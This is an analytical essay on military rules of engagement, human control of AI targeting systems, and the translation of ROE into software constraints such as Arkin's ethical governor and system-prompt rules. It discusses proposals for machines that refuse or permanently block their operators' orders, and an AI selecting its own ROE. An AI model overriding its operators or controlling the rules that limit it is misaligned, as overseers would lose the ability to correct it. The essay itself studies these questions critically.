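# Rules of engagement for military AI and the requirement that a human decide

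## Rules of engagement, commanders and the human in the loop

Rules of engagement (ROE) are orders from a competent authority that set out when, where, how and against whom a military force may use force or take provocative action. They bind fighter pilots, ship captains and soldiers at checkpoints. Armed forces now use artificial intelligence (AI) to find and rank targets, and their officials usually promise that a human will decide whether to use force and that the software will only inform the decision. How well those promises hold depends partly on choices that people make long before a strike, when they write the rules and design the software.

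### What the rules are and who issues them

*Rules of Engagement as an Example of a Security Protocol* (Marcinko, 2024) describes rules of engagement as a blend of legal, policy and operational considerations. The chapter *Rules of Engagement* (2020) in the US Army's legal handbook divides their purposes into the same three categories. The legal purpose is to keep a force within domestic and international law. The policy purpose is to make the force's conduct serve the government's aims, so a government may forbid a target or weapon that the law allows, perhaps to avoid escalation or keep world opinion on its side. The operational purpose belongs to the commander, the officer who has authority over a unit and answers for its actions. A senior commander can grant or withhold a weapon or tactic to suit the mission.

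ROE are therefore often stricter than the law, and a government can relax them without changing the law. Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, has disparaged "stupid rules of engagement" meant to limit civilian harm, according to Common Dreams' *As Hegseth Touts Autonomous Warfare Command, Human Rights Expert Pushes Civilian Protections*. He can remove restrictions that earlier governments added as policy, but the legal minimum still applies.

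In the United States, the secretary of defense approves a standing set of rules, much of it secret, and commanders further down add rules for a region or a mission. In an example from *Rules of Engagement*, a task force commander receives rules that don't limit "unobserved indirect fire", meaning artillery or mortar fire at a spot that no observer can see. He adds a limit to the rules he sends to his own units, and the secretary must be told because this makes the approved rules stricter. Military lawyers, called judge advocates, help draft the rules and train troops in them, but the commander remains responsible for them. A US commander in the field may generally use any available weapon or tactic without asking first, unless someone higher up has restricted it.

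Put in plain words, some typical rules would run like this:

- You may defend your unit against an attack, or against the threat of an imminent one.
- You may attack members of a force that the authorities have declared hostile, whatever they are doing at the time, unless they are surrendering or are out of the fight through wounds or sickness.
- Do not fire artillery at a place that no observer can see unless your commander permits it.

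ROE limit the use of force but leave a good deal of judgement to the people who apply them. It is simple to check whether an observer can see the target, but harder to judge whether an approaching driver means to attack, and the US rules leave that to an assessment of all the facts and circumstances known at the time. Vestner (2021), in *Military Operations and Artificial Intelligence*, groups ROE with strategy, doctrine, plans and orders as instruments for preparing and running operations. Unlike ROE, doctrine sets out a force's accepted methods of fighting.

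### One strike, from detection to assessment

Whatever the ROE allow, every strike in an armed conflict must also comply with international humanitarian law (IHL), the law governing conduct in war. The principle of distinction requires attackers to tell combatants and military objects apart from civilians and civilian objects, and to target only combatants and military objects. The principle of proportionality, as Verity Coyle of the campaign group Human Rights Watch told Common Dreams, forbids civilian harm that would be excessive compared with the military gain. The principle of precautions in attack requires commanders to do what is feasible to verify targets and minimize civilian casualties.

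Soldiers call the sequence that leads to a strike the "kill chain". For targets that appear at short notice, US forces divide it into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. Suppose a drone's camera passes over a lorry that is parked beside a farmhouse and may be carrying a rocket launcher.

1. Find: an intelligence analyst notices the lorry, or software that scans the video flags it for her.
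2. Fix: the analyst compares the sighting with other evidence, such as older images or intercepted radio traffic, and establishes what the lorry is and exactly where it stands.
3. Track: the drone's crew keep the camera on the lorry and note who comes and goes.
4. Target: staff officers propose a weapon and estimate the harm to anyone in the farmhouse. A lawyer advises whether the lorry is a lawful target and whether the ROE permit this weapon in this place. The commander weighs all this and approves the strike, refuses it or waits.
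5. Engage: the weapon operator, who may be a pilot or a launcher crew, confirms that the lorry in the sights is the one the commander approved, and fires. If a family walks out of the house, the operator can hold fire.
6. Assess: analysts study the footage to establish what the weapon hit, and the commander decides whether to strike again.

This is a simplified case. A soldier under fire goes through roughly the whole sequence alone in seconds, while staffs planning an air campaign may spend weeks on the first four steps.

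Responsibility falls mainly on the commander. Lyngaas's 2026 CNN report, *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*, found that the law makes commanders responsible for lethal targeting decisions but places no explicit limits on where in the kill chain they may use AI. The Pentagon's targeting doctrine, revised in April 2026, also makes commanders answerable for priorities, effects and timing in their area, whatever automated tools they use, according to a Bloomberg story that Formosa Deportiva reprinted as *El Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la IA*.

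Yet the commander who approves the strike on the lorry relies on other people, and increasingly on software, to find it, identify it and watch it. The policy brief *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain* uses the term "distributed agency" for this arrangement, in which targeting takes place across many locations and networked systems. The decision to strike is the last in a series of smaller decisions, and an early mistake about what the lorry is can remain uncorrected when she approves the strike.

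### Tools that advise and weapons that select

AI can enter this sequence in two different ways. One is through a decision-support system, which is software that gathers, ranks or recommends but leaves the decision to a person. In a demonstration that Lyngaas describes, the Pentagon's chief AI officer showed the Maven Smart System, built by the US data company Palantir, identifying possible targets and moving them into a queue for military leaders to consider. Staff had previously moved those detections by hand between eight or nine systems. War on the Rocks' *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain* describes systems that now fuse intelligence, nominate and prioritize targets, and increasingly use generative models to reason across all of this information.

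An autonomous weapon system, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human intervention. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) explains in *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019) that the user of such a weapon chooses only a general type of target and does not know exactly what the weapon will strike, or when or where, whereas someone who launches an ordinary guided weapon has chosen the target, time and place.

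Autonomy in this sense does not require AI. Most of the autonomous weapons that the ICRC reviewed were defences against incoming missiles, rockets and aircraft, and ran on simple rule-based software. The ICRC cites a 2017 survey by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute that found 154 weapon systems with some autonomy in targeting. Of these, 49 met the ICRC's definition of an autonomous weapon, and in another 50 the machine recognised targets but a human operator decided whether to attack. So a fairly crude gun on a ship may count as an autonomous weapon, while a far more capable AI model that reads intelligence reports and drafts target lists does not. *Algorithms of war* (Stewart and Hinds, 2023) pointed out that systems supporting human decisions had received less attention than autonomous weapons.

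### In, on and out of the loop

People usually classify these systems by where the human stands in relation to a "loop", which *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) describes as a general stand-in for a decision-making process. The Cipher Brief's *Human vs. Machine* gives the standard definitions. With a human in the loop, the system cannot apply force until a person authorises it. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can override it. With a human out of the loop, the system selects targets and applies force without human authorisation, supervision or intervention.

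Each of these labels means little in practice unless certain conditions are met. According to the ICRC, a supervisor on the loop needs to understand the situation, have enough time to step in, and have a working means of doing so, such as a radio link. The Lieber Institute's *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* lists similar conditions for the person in the loop: a communications link, time to decide and attention to spare.

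Whether a human is in the loop also depends on which steps the loop includes. An essay in Providence, a US journal of Christianity and foreign policy, illustrates this with the AMRAAM, a radar-guided missile that entered service in 1991. The pilot picks up another aircraft on radar, establishes that it is hostile and releases the missile. The missile flies to a pre-set volume of sky, switches on its own radar, picks up the aircraft and calculates a course to hit it. Nobody approves that course, so the human is in the loop only if it includes the pilot's choice of target and decision to fire as well as the last stretch of the missile's flight.

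This ambiguity matters when officials offer reassurance. A Pentagon official told Lyngaas that a human operator "has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities". That is close to a contradiction under the standard definitions, because an autonomous weapon is one that needs no further authorisation to attack. The statement makes sense only if the person who switched the weapon on counts as being in the loop. Providence denies that keeping a human in the loop has ever been general US policy. It finds only one explicit commitment, which concerns nuclear weapons, while the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons asks for "appropriate levels of human judgment" instead.

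The same essay's deeper complaint is that loop language leads people to start from the machine's task and then look for somewhere to put the human. It would be better to define the human's task first and then ask where a machine could help. Deveraux (2026), in a monograph for the US Army War College, takes a compatible view, arguing that policy should define human judgement across the whole engagement rather than fixate on what an operator can do after activating the weapon.

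Terms such as "human in the loop" are even less informative for decision-support systems. Because this software only recommends actions, a human is in the loop by default, however little that person contributes.

### A red line in two parts

In its strict form, the red line that armed forces draw around AI requires that a human decide whether to use force and that the AI not sway that decision. Officials state the first requirement bluntly. "We follow the law and humans make decisions," Hegseth told a Senate committee in spring 2026, according to Lyngaas. General John Murray, then head of US Army Futures Command, would let automated systems fire at drones and missiles that met pre-set criteria. But for lethal force against a person, he told Breaking Defense in about 2021, "you have to have a human in that decision-making process".

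They are more guarded about influence. The US Army's *Leadership*, an essay on AI in decision-making, comes close to stating both parts together. It calls for a human in the loop, or at least on it, and argues that technology should assist commanders but "should not supplant their decision making". France's Defence Ethics Committee takes a similar position in the Ministry of Armed Forces' *Opinion on the Use of Artificial Intelligence Technologies* (2025). It accepts that input from AI "may be useful or even necessary", but holds that human decisions must remain subordinate to an assessment of the situation for which command is responsible. Both texts forbid AI to take the commander's place, but neither goes as far as the strict version of the red line, which would also forbid it to change her mind.

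Armies buy this software to change decisions. The US Army's *Army teams with industry to refine AI potential supporting command and control* lists informing commanders' decisions among the aims of its new command system, and gives the overall goal as human decisions "at machine speed". General Robert Brown, who had overseen hundreds of exercises and wargames as commander of US Army Pacific, said in remarks reported by Breaking Defense (2019) that when a commander has good reason to trust the data, analytics might be "75 percent of your decision", with the commander's art making up the rest.

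In the lorry example, the software might compare the drone's video with older images and warn that the farmhouse has been serving as a clinic, leading the commander to call off the strike. The AI would have swayed her, and it would be good that it did. Advice is useless if it can never change a decision, so a ban on swaying the commander, taken literally, would ban any useful advice.

The promise therefore needs an interpretation that allows some kinds of influence and excludes others. It might let the AI change what the commander knows but leave the weighing to her, though ranking targets and choosing what to leave off the screen already involve some weighing. Or it could let the AI recommend anything, provided that the commander is in a position to refuse. Whether she is depends on her circumstances and on how well she resists automation bias, the tendency to follow automated advice even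 against other evidence. Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, told a US congressional commission in September 2026 that the person making the final decision often lacks the information, the time or the ability to challenge a recommendation. "The approval button alone does not demonstrate the control," she said, as quoted in Military Times' *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026).

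Armed forces have not settled on an answer. According to an article on The Cove, the Australian Army's professional education site, published Australian doctrine sets no standard for a commander to meet when an AI has written the recommendation and the whole decision takes less than 90 seconds.

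## How rules of engagement settle which tasks an AI system may perform

Decisions about which tasks an AI system may perform fall into three layers, the first of which is settled long before a commander sees a recommendation. Engineers build design-time limits into the system before an armed force fields it, such as which objects it can recognise and whether it has any connection to a weapon's firing circuit. Operators cannot change these limits. Commanders can adjust the mission settings before or during an operation. These settings control the area the system searches, how long it runs and which types of target it flags. The last layer is the order given at the moment, when someone approves, refuses or calls off a particular strike.

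In the case of the lorry beside the farmhouse, the designers determined whether the software can tell a rocket launcher from a load of pipes. Headquarters allowed the software to search this valley for rocket launchers today, and the commander decides what to do about the lorry.

Governments and commanders issue rules of engagement (ROE) for an operation and change them as it goes on, so strictly speaking ROE are not built into a military AI. They mostly govern the mission settings and who may give the final order, and they can only permit or forbid behaviour that the system's design makes possible. If nobody trained the software to recognise ambulances, no rule can make it recognise them, and a rule can at most keep the system away from places where ambulances are likely. It is more worrying when the designers have included a mode in which the system fires by itself, because one set of ROE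 can forbid that mode and the next can allow it without any engineer being involved.

Part of the US ROE stays in force between operations, which complicates this a little. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Standing Rules of Engagement/Standing Rules for the Use of Force* (2005) sets out basic policies for US commanders. According to *Purpose And Scope*, a Navy training text, these policies remain "in effect until rescinded", and "supplemental measures" can add to them. *Hegseth’s 'Stupid Rules of Engagement' Line and What ROE Actually Do* (2026) still treats the 2005 instruction as the basis of the US system. Because the standing rules are much older than today's AI, any rules specific to AI are presumably in the supplemental measures.

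ROE also do not assign tasks. The *Sanremo Handbook on Rules of Engagement* (Cole, Drew and colleagues, 2009) is an unclassified menu of model rules that any country could use, written by officers from Britain, Canada, Australia and the United States. In its account, operations orders assign missions and tasks, while ROE authorise or limit, among other things, "the employment of certain specific capabilities". An AI tool that nominates targets is such a capability. ROE can allow a unit to use it, but an operations order has to send the unit to look for rocket launchers.

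### From national policy to a request for change

A government first decides what it will let machines do at all. In 2021, for example, France's Defence Ethics Committee said that France would neither develop nor use fully autonomous weapons, as Vestner recounts. In the United States, Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 also requires senior officials to review some autonomous weapons.

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, obliges a state to determine whether using a new weapon would break international law in some or all circumstances. According to Jevglevskaja's *International Law and Weapons Review*, the duty applies before a state develops, buys or modifies the weapon. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but its own policy requires similar reviews. Reviewers assess the weapon in its expected use, so their approval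 does not make any particular strike lawful. The article covers any new "weapon, means or method of warfare". That plainly includes a missile that picks its own target, but software that only nominates targets is a harder case because it fires nothing, and a state that wants to avoid the review could argue that none is required.

Testing supplies the facts that reviewers need, and that the people who draft ROE will need later. For lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS), *Scenario Compendium for the Legal, Operational and Technical Analysis of LAWS* (Persi Paoli, Puscas and Afina, 2026) suggests asking what data the developers trained the system on, what its performance depends on, and whether it would comply with the law at least as reliably as a non-autonomous weapon used for the same effect. It also suggests working backwards from an intended use to the technical requirements, such as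 sensing accuracy, a human override, or the precision of geofencing, which keeps a system inside a virtual boundary. This gives officers and lawyers a say in the design while engineers can still change it. *Responsible by Design* (2025), by GC REAIM, an international commission that the Dutch government set up, likewise calls for building in legal and ethical compliance from the earliest stages of development. In its foreword, two Dutch ministers warn of a mismatch between training data and the situation on the ground. A test result holds only for conditions like those of the test, so drafters need to know those conditions to write them into a rule.

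Cole and colleagues recommend that a cell of operations officers, lawyers and policy advisers draft the ROE. The cell studies the mission, lists the tasks in the operations order and picks rules from the numbered menu. Every set of ROE must include rules on certain subjects, such as unit self-defence and carrying weapons, even if the rule is a prohibition. Many rules contain the word "SPECIFY", which the drafter replaces with a place, a weapon or a group of people. If the menu lacks a suitable rule, the drafter writes one under a spare number. Finally, the cell checks whether the unit could carry out its tasks under these rules.

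The Sanremo menu has no series for AI, but parts of it could easily be adapted. Series 31 governs how units identify targets. One rule requires visual identification, and another requires a specified number of means from a list that includes thermal imaging, intercepted signals and the target's movements. Rule 31D forbids using information from a specified source to identify targets. A drafter could turn it into a workable rule about AI by naming an AI classifier as the source.

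When the ROE don't mention a capability, commanders under the Sanremo approach must assume that they have no authority to use it, except in self-defence. In the United States the presumption is mostly the opposite, and a commander may use any available weapon or tactic that no higher authority has restricted. If a software update adds an AI feature that the drafters had never heard of, a commander under the Sanremo approach may use it only in self-defence, while an American commander may use it once it has passed any reviews that apply.

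Approved rules then pass down the chain of command, with authority delegated in parts. A senior commander can "retain" a rule, which leaves it dormant until that commander activates it for a single case or for a set period, area or mission. Lower commanders may tighten the rules they receive but may not exceed them. Retention suits AI because an army can issue a battalion with software that nominates targets automatically and still keep the authority to use that function at a higher headquarters.

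A commander who finds the rules unsuitable has to ask for new ones, and Cole and colleagues give a sample exchange. The commander of a naval anti-smuggling operation requests two rules, one allowing force against anyone who uses force to interfere with the mission and one allowing entry into a coastal state's territorial sea. The superior approves the use of force but refuses entry because the UN Secretary-General has diplomatic action pending. The reply repeats every rule still in force, so commanders need to keep only the latest message. Its opening paragraph mistakenly authorises rule 20C, which the commander already had, and the correct rule, 20D, appears only further down. An officer would work out what the superior meant, but anyone who copied the message into a machine's settings would have to catch the mistake.

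### Vestner's case for regulating AI through ROE

Vestner, a researcher at the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, argues in *Rules of Engagement as a Regulatory Framework for Military Artificial Intelligence* (Lieber Institute, 2024) that armed forces should use rules of engagement to regulate AI.

His main interest is human-machine teaming, including how people and software divide the work and when it has to pass back to a person. Rules of engagement (ROE) could specify where operators may use a system and for which tasks. They could state whether a person must control the system directly, share control with it or only supervise it. They could also set time checks, bar the system from engaging specified targets, or require it to flag unexpected events. ROE could lay down when the operator must inform a superior, ask for authority or consult a lawyer, and when a changed algorithm needs a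 new legal review.

Vestner prefers ROE because they are holistic, specific, and concrete yet flexible. By "holistic" he means that ROE already combine political, military and legal considerations and have room for ethical ones. That is true, but it hardly distinguishes ROE from doctrine. In his 2021 paper, Vestner said doctrine should set ethical standards and rule out delegating certain functions to AI across all the services. A general ban on machines choosing human targets seems safer in doctrine, because a rule written for one operation lapses when the operation ends.

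A better argument is that limits should depend on the system and where it is used. Software that manages health care needs different limits from a missile, and a drone that is safe to use over open sea may be dangerous over a town. According to the ICRC (2026), forces have generally used autonomous weapons where there are no civilians, and often under human supervision. It warns that the limits on place and target are loosening. As Persi Paoli and colleagues summarise it, the ICRC recommends limiting the duration, area, scale and situation of use. Drafters of ROE already set limits of this sort for other weapons.

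Flexibility is a more mixed advantage. When events change, a commander with the right authority can change a rule quickly, without waiting for a new doctrine or treaty. But changing a rule produces no new evidence about the software. If engineers have tested a classifier only in desert, a rule extending its use to a city takes an afternoon to write, while finding out whether the classifier works there might take months. Vestner also warns that AI could make ROE too finely graded and too quick to change for officers to oversee properly. He mentions a suggestion that an AI might choose which ROE apply, based on its surroundings. That would give the software control over the rules meant to limit it.

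According to the Sanremo handbook, ROE are binding commands in some countries but only guidance in others, where a limit on AI that appears only in the ROE would be weaker. The handbook also keeps tactical instructions out of ROE, and a duty to report odd behaviour by the software looks a lot like one. That duty might fit better in tactical directives, which regulate how a force uses a particular weapon system. Vestner describes these directives but doesn't explain why ROE should be used instead. His clause about new legal reviews could be a useful reminder, but Article 36 already covers modified weapons, and an operator in a command post is badly placed to notice that an algorithm has changed.

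So the proposal works best for the mission settings, because ROE are good at fitting a known system to a particular operation but poor at deciding what the system should be. Vestner's own account fits this reading. He expects formal orders to become irrelevant for controlling AI, because people will instruct it through its initial development, the parameters they program for a mission and their inputs during the operation. These correspond closely to the three layers. Orders to people will remain, since someone still has to tell the weapon operator to fire or to hold.

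### Rules that let a machine refuse

The phrase "robot rules of engagement" refers to a different idea from Vestner's. Soldiers have a duty to refuse a manifestly unlawful order, and in *The Duty to Take Precautions in Hostilities, and the Disobeying of Orders* (2021), Grimal and Pollard concluded that a machine should refuse such orders too. Their rules would have the machine check the orders people give it, whereas Vestner's would govern what people may have a machine do.

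The check has four stages. First, the machine authenticates the order. Second, it tests the order against distinction, proportionality and precautions, and keeps testing as the situation develops. Third, it compares the order with other treaties, military manuals and rules of engagement. Finally, it either follows the order or refuses it in one of three ways. In a passive refusal, it tells the order-giver about the problem but will accept a similar order. In an active refusal, it rejects the order at once, though the order-giver may try again. In a preventative refusal, it also blocks similar orders from then on.

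In one of Grimal and Pollard's scenarios, a fighter pilot in a dogfight decides to fire. The aircraft's AI knows that debris could hit troops on the ground, a risk the pilot has missed in bad weather, and it may refuse. In another, someone orders a machine to obtain information "by any means necessary", and it must refuse to torture anyone even if national doctrine has come to allow torture. Cole and colleagues hold that ROE must never permit unlawful targeting. Grimal and Pollard in effect want a machine that enforces such limits against its own side.

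Grimal and Pollard's argument is weakest on proportionality. They believe that programmers can assign values to people and objects and turn the values into code, and they write about future machines advanced enough to seem "conscious". But no accepted figure exists for how many civilian lives a bridge is worth, and the comparison the law requires depends on facts about the campaign that the machine may not have. Oddly, they also accept that the machine might skip the stage that contains the ROE in a dogfight, because everything moves so fast. The first item on the Sanremo checklist for human planners is whether they have authority under ROE or orders, and if they don't, the attack stops there.

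A much simpler version of the idea seems sound. A lock could compare a target's coordinates with a no-strike list or a boundary, which takes no moral judgement. Because it could only withhold force, it would not attack anyone on its own. It could still get people killed by blocking fire at the wrong time, for example when a ship's crew needed to shoot down an incoming missile. It would also cross the strict red line against AI influence, but few people who worry about military AI would want it removed.

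### Six tasks in a fictional unit

Persi Paoli and colleagues leave rules of engagement out of their fictional scenarios so that each state can add its own without putting sensitive details into a shared document. The following example shows how a state might add them.

A drone company is watching a valley road for rocket launchers, and villagers still use the road. The company's AI system can help with six tasks, and the ROE mark each one as permitted, permitted with approval, or forbidden. The brigade's lawyers have written a rule under a spare number, 31G, which requires an analyst to identify every target from live imagery before it goes forward. (The ready-made Sanremo rule on identification by "visual means" would not quite do, because it has binoculars and periscopes in mind, and the handbook lists electro-optical sensors such as a drone's camera separately.)

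A week later the villagers leave the northern end of the valley and the rocket fire gets worse. The company commander asks for a change, and the brigade commander authorises rule 31H for the northern zone for 72 hours. Under 31H the system may identify a launcher by itself if thermal imaging and the vehicle's movements both indicate one.

| Task | What the AI does | Under rule 31G | In the northern zone, under rule 31H |
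|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | Flags vehicles in the drone's video | Permitted | Permitted |
| Classify | Labels a vehicle as a rocket launcher | Permitted with approval: an analyst confirms each label | Permitted |
| Track | Keeps the camera on the vehicle | Permitted | Permitted |
| Nominate | Puts the vehicle in the commander's target queue | Permitted with approval: the analyst sends it forward | Permitted |
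| Recommend a weapon | Proposes a missile and estimates the harm nearby | Permitted with approval: a weapons officer checks the estimate | Permitted with approval |
| Release | Fires the missile | Forbidden: an operator fires on the commander's order | Forbidden |

Changing the rule from 31G to 31H alters two rows, those for classifying and nominating. The AI still may not release a weapon, so a spokesperson could truthfully say, both before and after the change, that a human makes every decision to fire. But under 31G the commander chose among vehicles that an analyst had already identified. Under 31H she may be the first person to ask whether the vehicle is a launcher, and the new rule gives her no extra time to find out.

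The requirement for two means of identification also protects less than it seems to. Series 31 treats thermal imaging and a target's track as separate means, which makes sense when different people read different instruments. In this unit the same software interprets both, so a single fault could make both readings wrong.

The table leaves out the design layer, which matters in at least two ways. If the engineers tested the thermal classifier only in winter, when a warm engine stands out against cold ground, Rule 31H permits a use in August that nobody has tested. Also, "forbidden" in the last row could mean either that the software has no link to the missile or that a setting disables the link. In the first case, no ROE message can make the software fire the missile. In the second, the next message could change the row to "permitted" within minutes.

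Delegation still provides some protection. The brigade commander has retained rule 31H, so the company commander cannot extend it to the southern zone, where the villagers remain. She can also have her analysts keep confirming every label in the north.

### Secrecy, allies and updates

Outsiders cannot check which tasks a real unit's ROE let an AI system perform. The Sanremo menu and the *Newport Rules of Engagement Handbook* are published guides to drafting ROE, but forces generally classify the rules they choose at the same level as the plan for the operation. When a ministry announces that its ROE require human approval, the public cannot see which tasks the approval covers, who gives it, or whether a later message changed the requirement. The secrecy has good reasons, since an enemy who knew that a drone company needed an analyst's confirmation would disguise his launchers as hay bales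 to fool the analyst. But it also makes a promise about ROE weaker public evidence than a promise about design, at least if the state lets independent experts inspect the design.

Coalitions add another difficulty because their members often fight under different rules. Cole and colleagues include a sample chart for four countries at sea. Two may fire warning shots freely, one needs permission from higher authority, and one may not fire them at all. A commander can work with such differences by giving each job to a ship whose rules allow it. AI makes this harder because one country's forces may receive output from another country's software. Suppose country A lets its software identify targets and country B insists on a human analyst. A's system labels a vehicle as a launcher and sends the label over a shared data link. The label appears on B's screens as an ordinary enemy symbol, so B's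 officers may break their own rules without knowing it. A rule modelled on 31D could forbid them to use identifications from A's software, but it would work only if every label included a record of its source.

Software updates are probably the hardest problem. A missile that passed its legal review in 2020 is much the same today, whereas a supplier may retrain a classifier every few weeks. Somebody has to decide when an update amounts to a modification that needs a new review. Correcting a spelling on a menu surely doesn't, but training the classifier to recognise a new type of launcher probably does. Grimal and Pollard mention "catastrophic forgetting", in which a self-learning system loses its skill at an old task when it takes on a new one, as when a program learns the board game Go and forgets how to play chess. A classifier trained to spot a new launcher might similarly get worse at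 telling the old ones from farm lorries.

No ROE message would record that change, and every row of the drone company's table would stay the same. An armed force could guard against this by authorising a particular version of the software rather than the whole system. After an update, classifying and nominating would then go back to "permitted with approval" until testers had checked the new version.

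## How rules are turned into software limits

An entry such as "permitted with approval" in the drone company's table has no effect until someone writes it as a condition a computer can test. Some orders can be translated almost directly. Suppose the brigade orders, "Until 0600 on Thursday, units may engage rocket launchers in the northern zone with guided missiles, but not within 500 metres of a site on the no-strike list." A programmer can split this sentence into five tests, and the software forwards a proposed strike to the commander only if it passes all of them.

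| Words in the order | Test in the software | What the test relies on |
|---|---|---|
| "Until 0600 on Thursday" | The clock shows an earlier time | A correct clock and time zone |
| "in the northern zone" | The target's coordinates fall inside a boundary on the map | An accurate position fix |
| "rocket launchers" | The classifier scores the vehicle as a launcher above some cut-off | The classifier and the cut-off |
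| "with guided missiles" | The proposed weapon is on a permitted list | A correct weapons record |
| "not within 500 metres of a site on the no-strike list" | The distance to every listed site is over 500 metres | A complete, current list |

The translation works because software can check most of these phrases against a clock, a map or a list. Air defence systems such as Aegis and Patriot have used limits of this kind for decades. Mistakes tend to come from the data. If a clinic opened in the farmhouse last week and nobody has added it to the list, a launcher parked outside still passes the last test.

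When data is missing, two wordings of a rule that mean the same thing in English can have opposite effects in software. A programmer could write the no-strike rule as "block the strike if the target is near a listed site" or as "allow the strike only if the target is far from every listed site". Suppose the drone loses its position fix, and the software treats any statement about an unknown location as false. The first wording is then dangerous, because the software treats "the target is near a listed site" as false and lets the strike go ahead. The second wording blocks the strike, since "the target is far from every listed site" also counts as false. *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues, 2026) adopts this convention for a monitor of military AI agents, where it sensibly prevents alarms about records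 that don't exist yet.

The row for rocket launchers differs from the others because it relies on a classifier, which produces a score, and someone has to choose the minimum score required.

Other phrases have no obvious test. No sensor measures hostile intent, so software can only look for signs, such as a car speeding towards a checkpoint and ignoring signals to stop. A man driving his wife to hospital while she is in labour may show the same signs. Article 50 of Additional Protocol I requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt, but it does not specify how much doubt, which a programmer would need to know. The ban on excessive civilian harm has no agreed numerical limit either. A programmer can replace each phrase with a number, but the software will then apply that number even when a careful officer would have decided differently.

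### Arkin's ethical governor

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, thought robots might obey the laws of war more consistently than soldiers, who can be angry, frightened or frustrated. *An Ethical Governor for Constraining Lethal Action in an Autonomous System* (Arkin, Ulam and Duncan, 2009) described a prototype that sits between the part of a robot that proposes actions and the part that carries them out. Its name comes from the governor that keeps a steam engine at a safe speed.

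The governor stores each constraint as a record containing its type (a prohibition or an obligation), its origin, a description in plain words, a flag that switches it on or off, and a logical formula. The formula protecting cultural property, for instance, is true when the robot has identified a target that is close to a cultural landmark. Constraints from the laws of war go into a long-term store, and changing them requires two-key permission. Constraints from the mission's ROE go into a short-term store.

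When the robot proposes to fire, the governor works through these steps:

1. It turns data from sensors, maps and mission orders into true-or-false statements, such as "the target is inside the kill zone".
2. It tests every active prohibition, and blocks the action if any of them applies.
3. It tests the active obligations, and blocks the action if none of them requires force.
4. It searches through the available weapons and release points for a combination that would destroy the target with the least collateral damage. It then looks up whether that much damage is acceptable for a target of this importance.
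5. If every step succeeds, it lets the robot fire. Otherwise it blocks the shot and reports which constraint was responsible, so that the robot can plan again and the operator knows why.

Arkin and colleagues tested this on a simulated drone. In one scenario, enemy soldiers gathered for a funeral in a cemetery, which counted as a cultural landmark, and the governor blocked the attack. In another, an enemy convoy stopped between a hospital, a block of flats and a taxi. The governor found a release point for a 500-pound bomb that would spare both buildings but might kill the people in the taxi, and it allowed the strike.

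The cemetery case is easy because it needs only a map. In the taxi case, the governor allowed the risk to the occupants because of a table with five levels of military necessity and four levels of collateral damage. Targets at the lowest level of necessity allow no collateral damage, while those at the highest allow even "high" damage. These values were hypothetical, but any real version would need values too, and whoever chose them would be judging proportionality before knowing the facts of a case like the taxi. Allowing "high" damage at the highest level of necessity also seems legally wrong unless "high" has a ceiling, because no target is important enough to make excessive harm lawful.

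The design holds fire by default, a good feature that later systems could copy. The prototype's weak point is its assumption that the robot can tell combatants from civilians and attach a sound measure of certainty to each identification. Someone sets the required certainty before the mission. If the sensors then label a school bus as a troop carrier, the governor can apply its constraints correctly and still let the robot fire on the bus.

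### Schieman's three obstacles

In *LAWS and the Law*, Schieman (2022), of the US Military Academy, disputed that legal compliance is a modest standard for a machine. A philosopher might say that a machine must first understand the law, which soldiers do even when they break it. Schieman identified three obstacles.

One difficulty is that rules differ in kind. Some are as concrete as a computer instruction to write a 0 when the value is 1, while others are as abstract as "treat people with respect". Rules also differ in whether they permit, require or forbid an action. The governor has records for prohibitions and obligations but none for permissions, and it fires only when an obligation applies. ROE, however, mostly permit a unit to attack rather than require it to. In the convoy scenario, this permission had become an obligation, "Enemy convoys must be engaged", which no sensible commander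 would want as a general rule.

Another obstacle is semantic variation, where the meaning of a word depends on the norms of a community. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I requires "all reasonable precautions" to avoid civilian losses in operations at sea or in the air. How strict this rule is depends on how a community interprets "reasonable". The meaning of "proportionate" varies in the same way.

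Finally, interpreting rules requires what Schieman calls global reasoning, because rules modify one another. The Hague Regulations of 1907 forbid killing enemies "treacherously". Lawyers read this as a ban on assassination, which is not clear from the sentence alone. Geneva law protects medical vehicles that carry the red cross or red crescent. In some counter-insurgency campaigns, ROE let soldiers attack unmarked vehicles that seemed to be giving medical care, partly because fighters used such vehicles to recover weapons. A programmer who coded "do not attack vehicles with a red cross" would get the wording right but miss the conflict between the law's purpose and the local rule.

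The best objection to all this is that a commander needs only a machine that behaves lawfully, whether or not it follows rules in a philosopher's sense. Schieman has some sympathy with this objection, but replies that a machine trained on examples of lawful conduct might learn something close to "never target civilians", with exceptions that nobody knows about until an unusual case arises. His reply seems right for an image classifier, but less clearly right for a large language model, which can be given the text of the rule.

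### Rules as written instructions

With a language model, the rules can stay in English. A developer or operator writes them into a system prompt, the standing text that the model receives before any request, without having to reduce a word like "reasonable" to a formula. This removes much of the semantic obstacle. But a rule in a prompt only makes some outputs more likely and others less likely, unlike a failed test in ordinary code, which stops the action every time.

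Models can answer most test questions about the rules correctly. *ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on 519 multiple-choice questions about the law of war, ROE and US military ethics regulations. The best model averaged about 95% and the worst about 81%. The models did worse at weighing competing values or applying proportionality than at picking out facts. One question describes an attack that would probably kill 15 civilians and bring a significant military advantage. The correct answer is that the attack may proceed only if the harm is not excessive and the unit takes feasible precautions. A model can choose that answer without assessing whether 15 deaths would be excessive.

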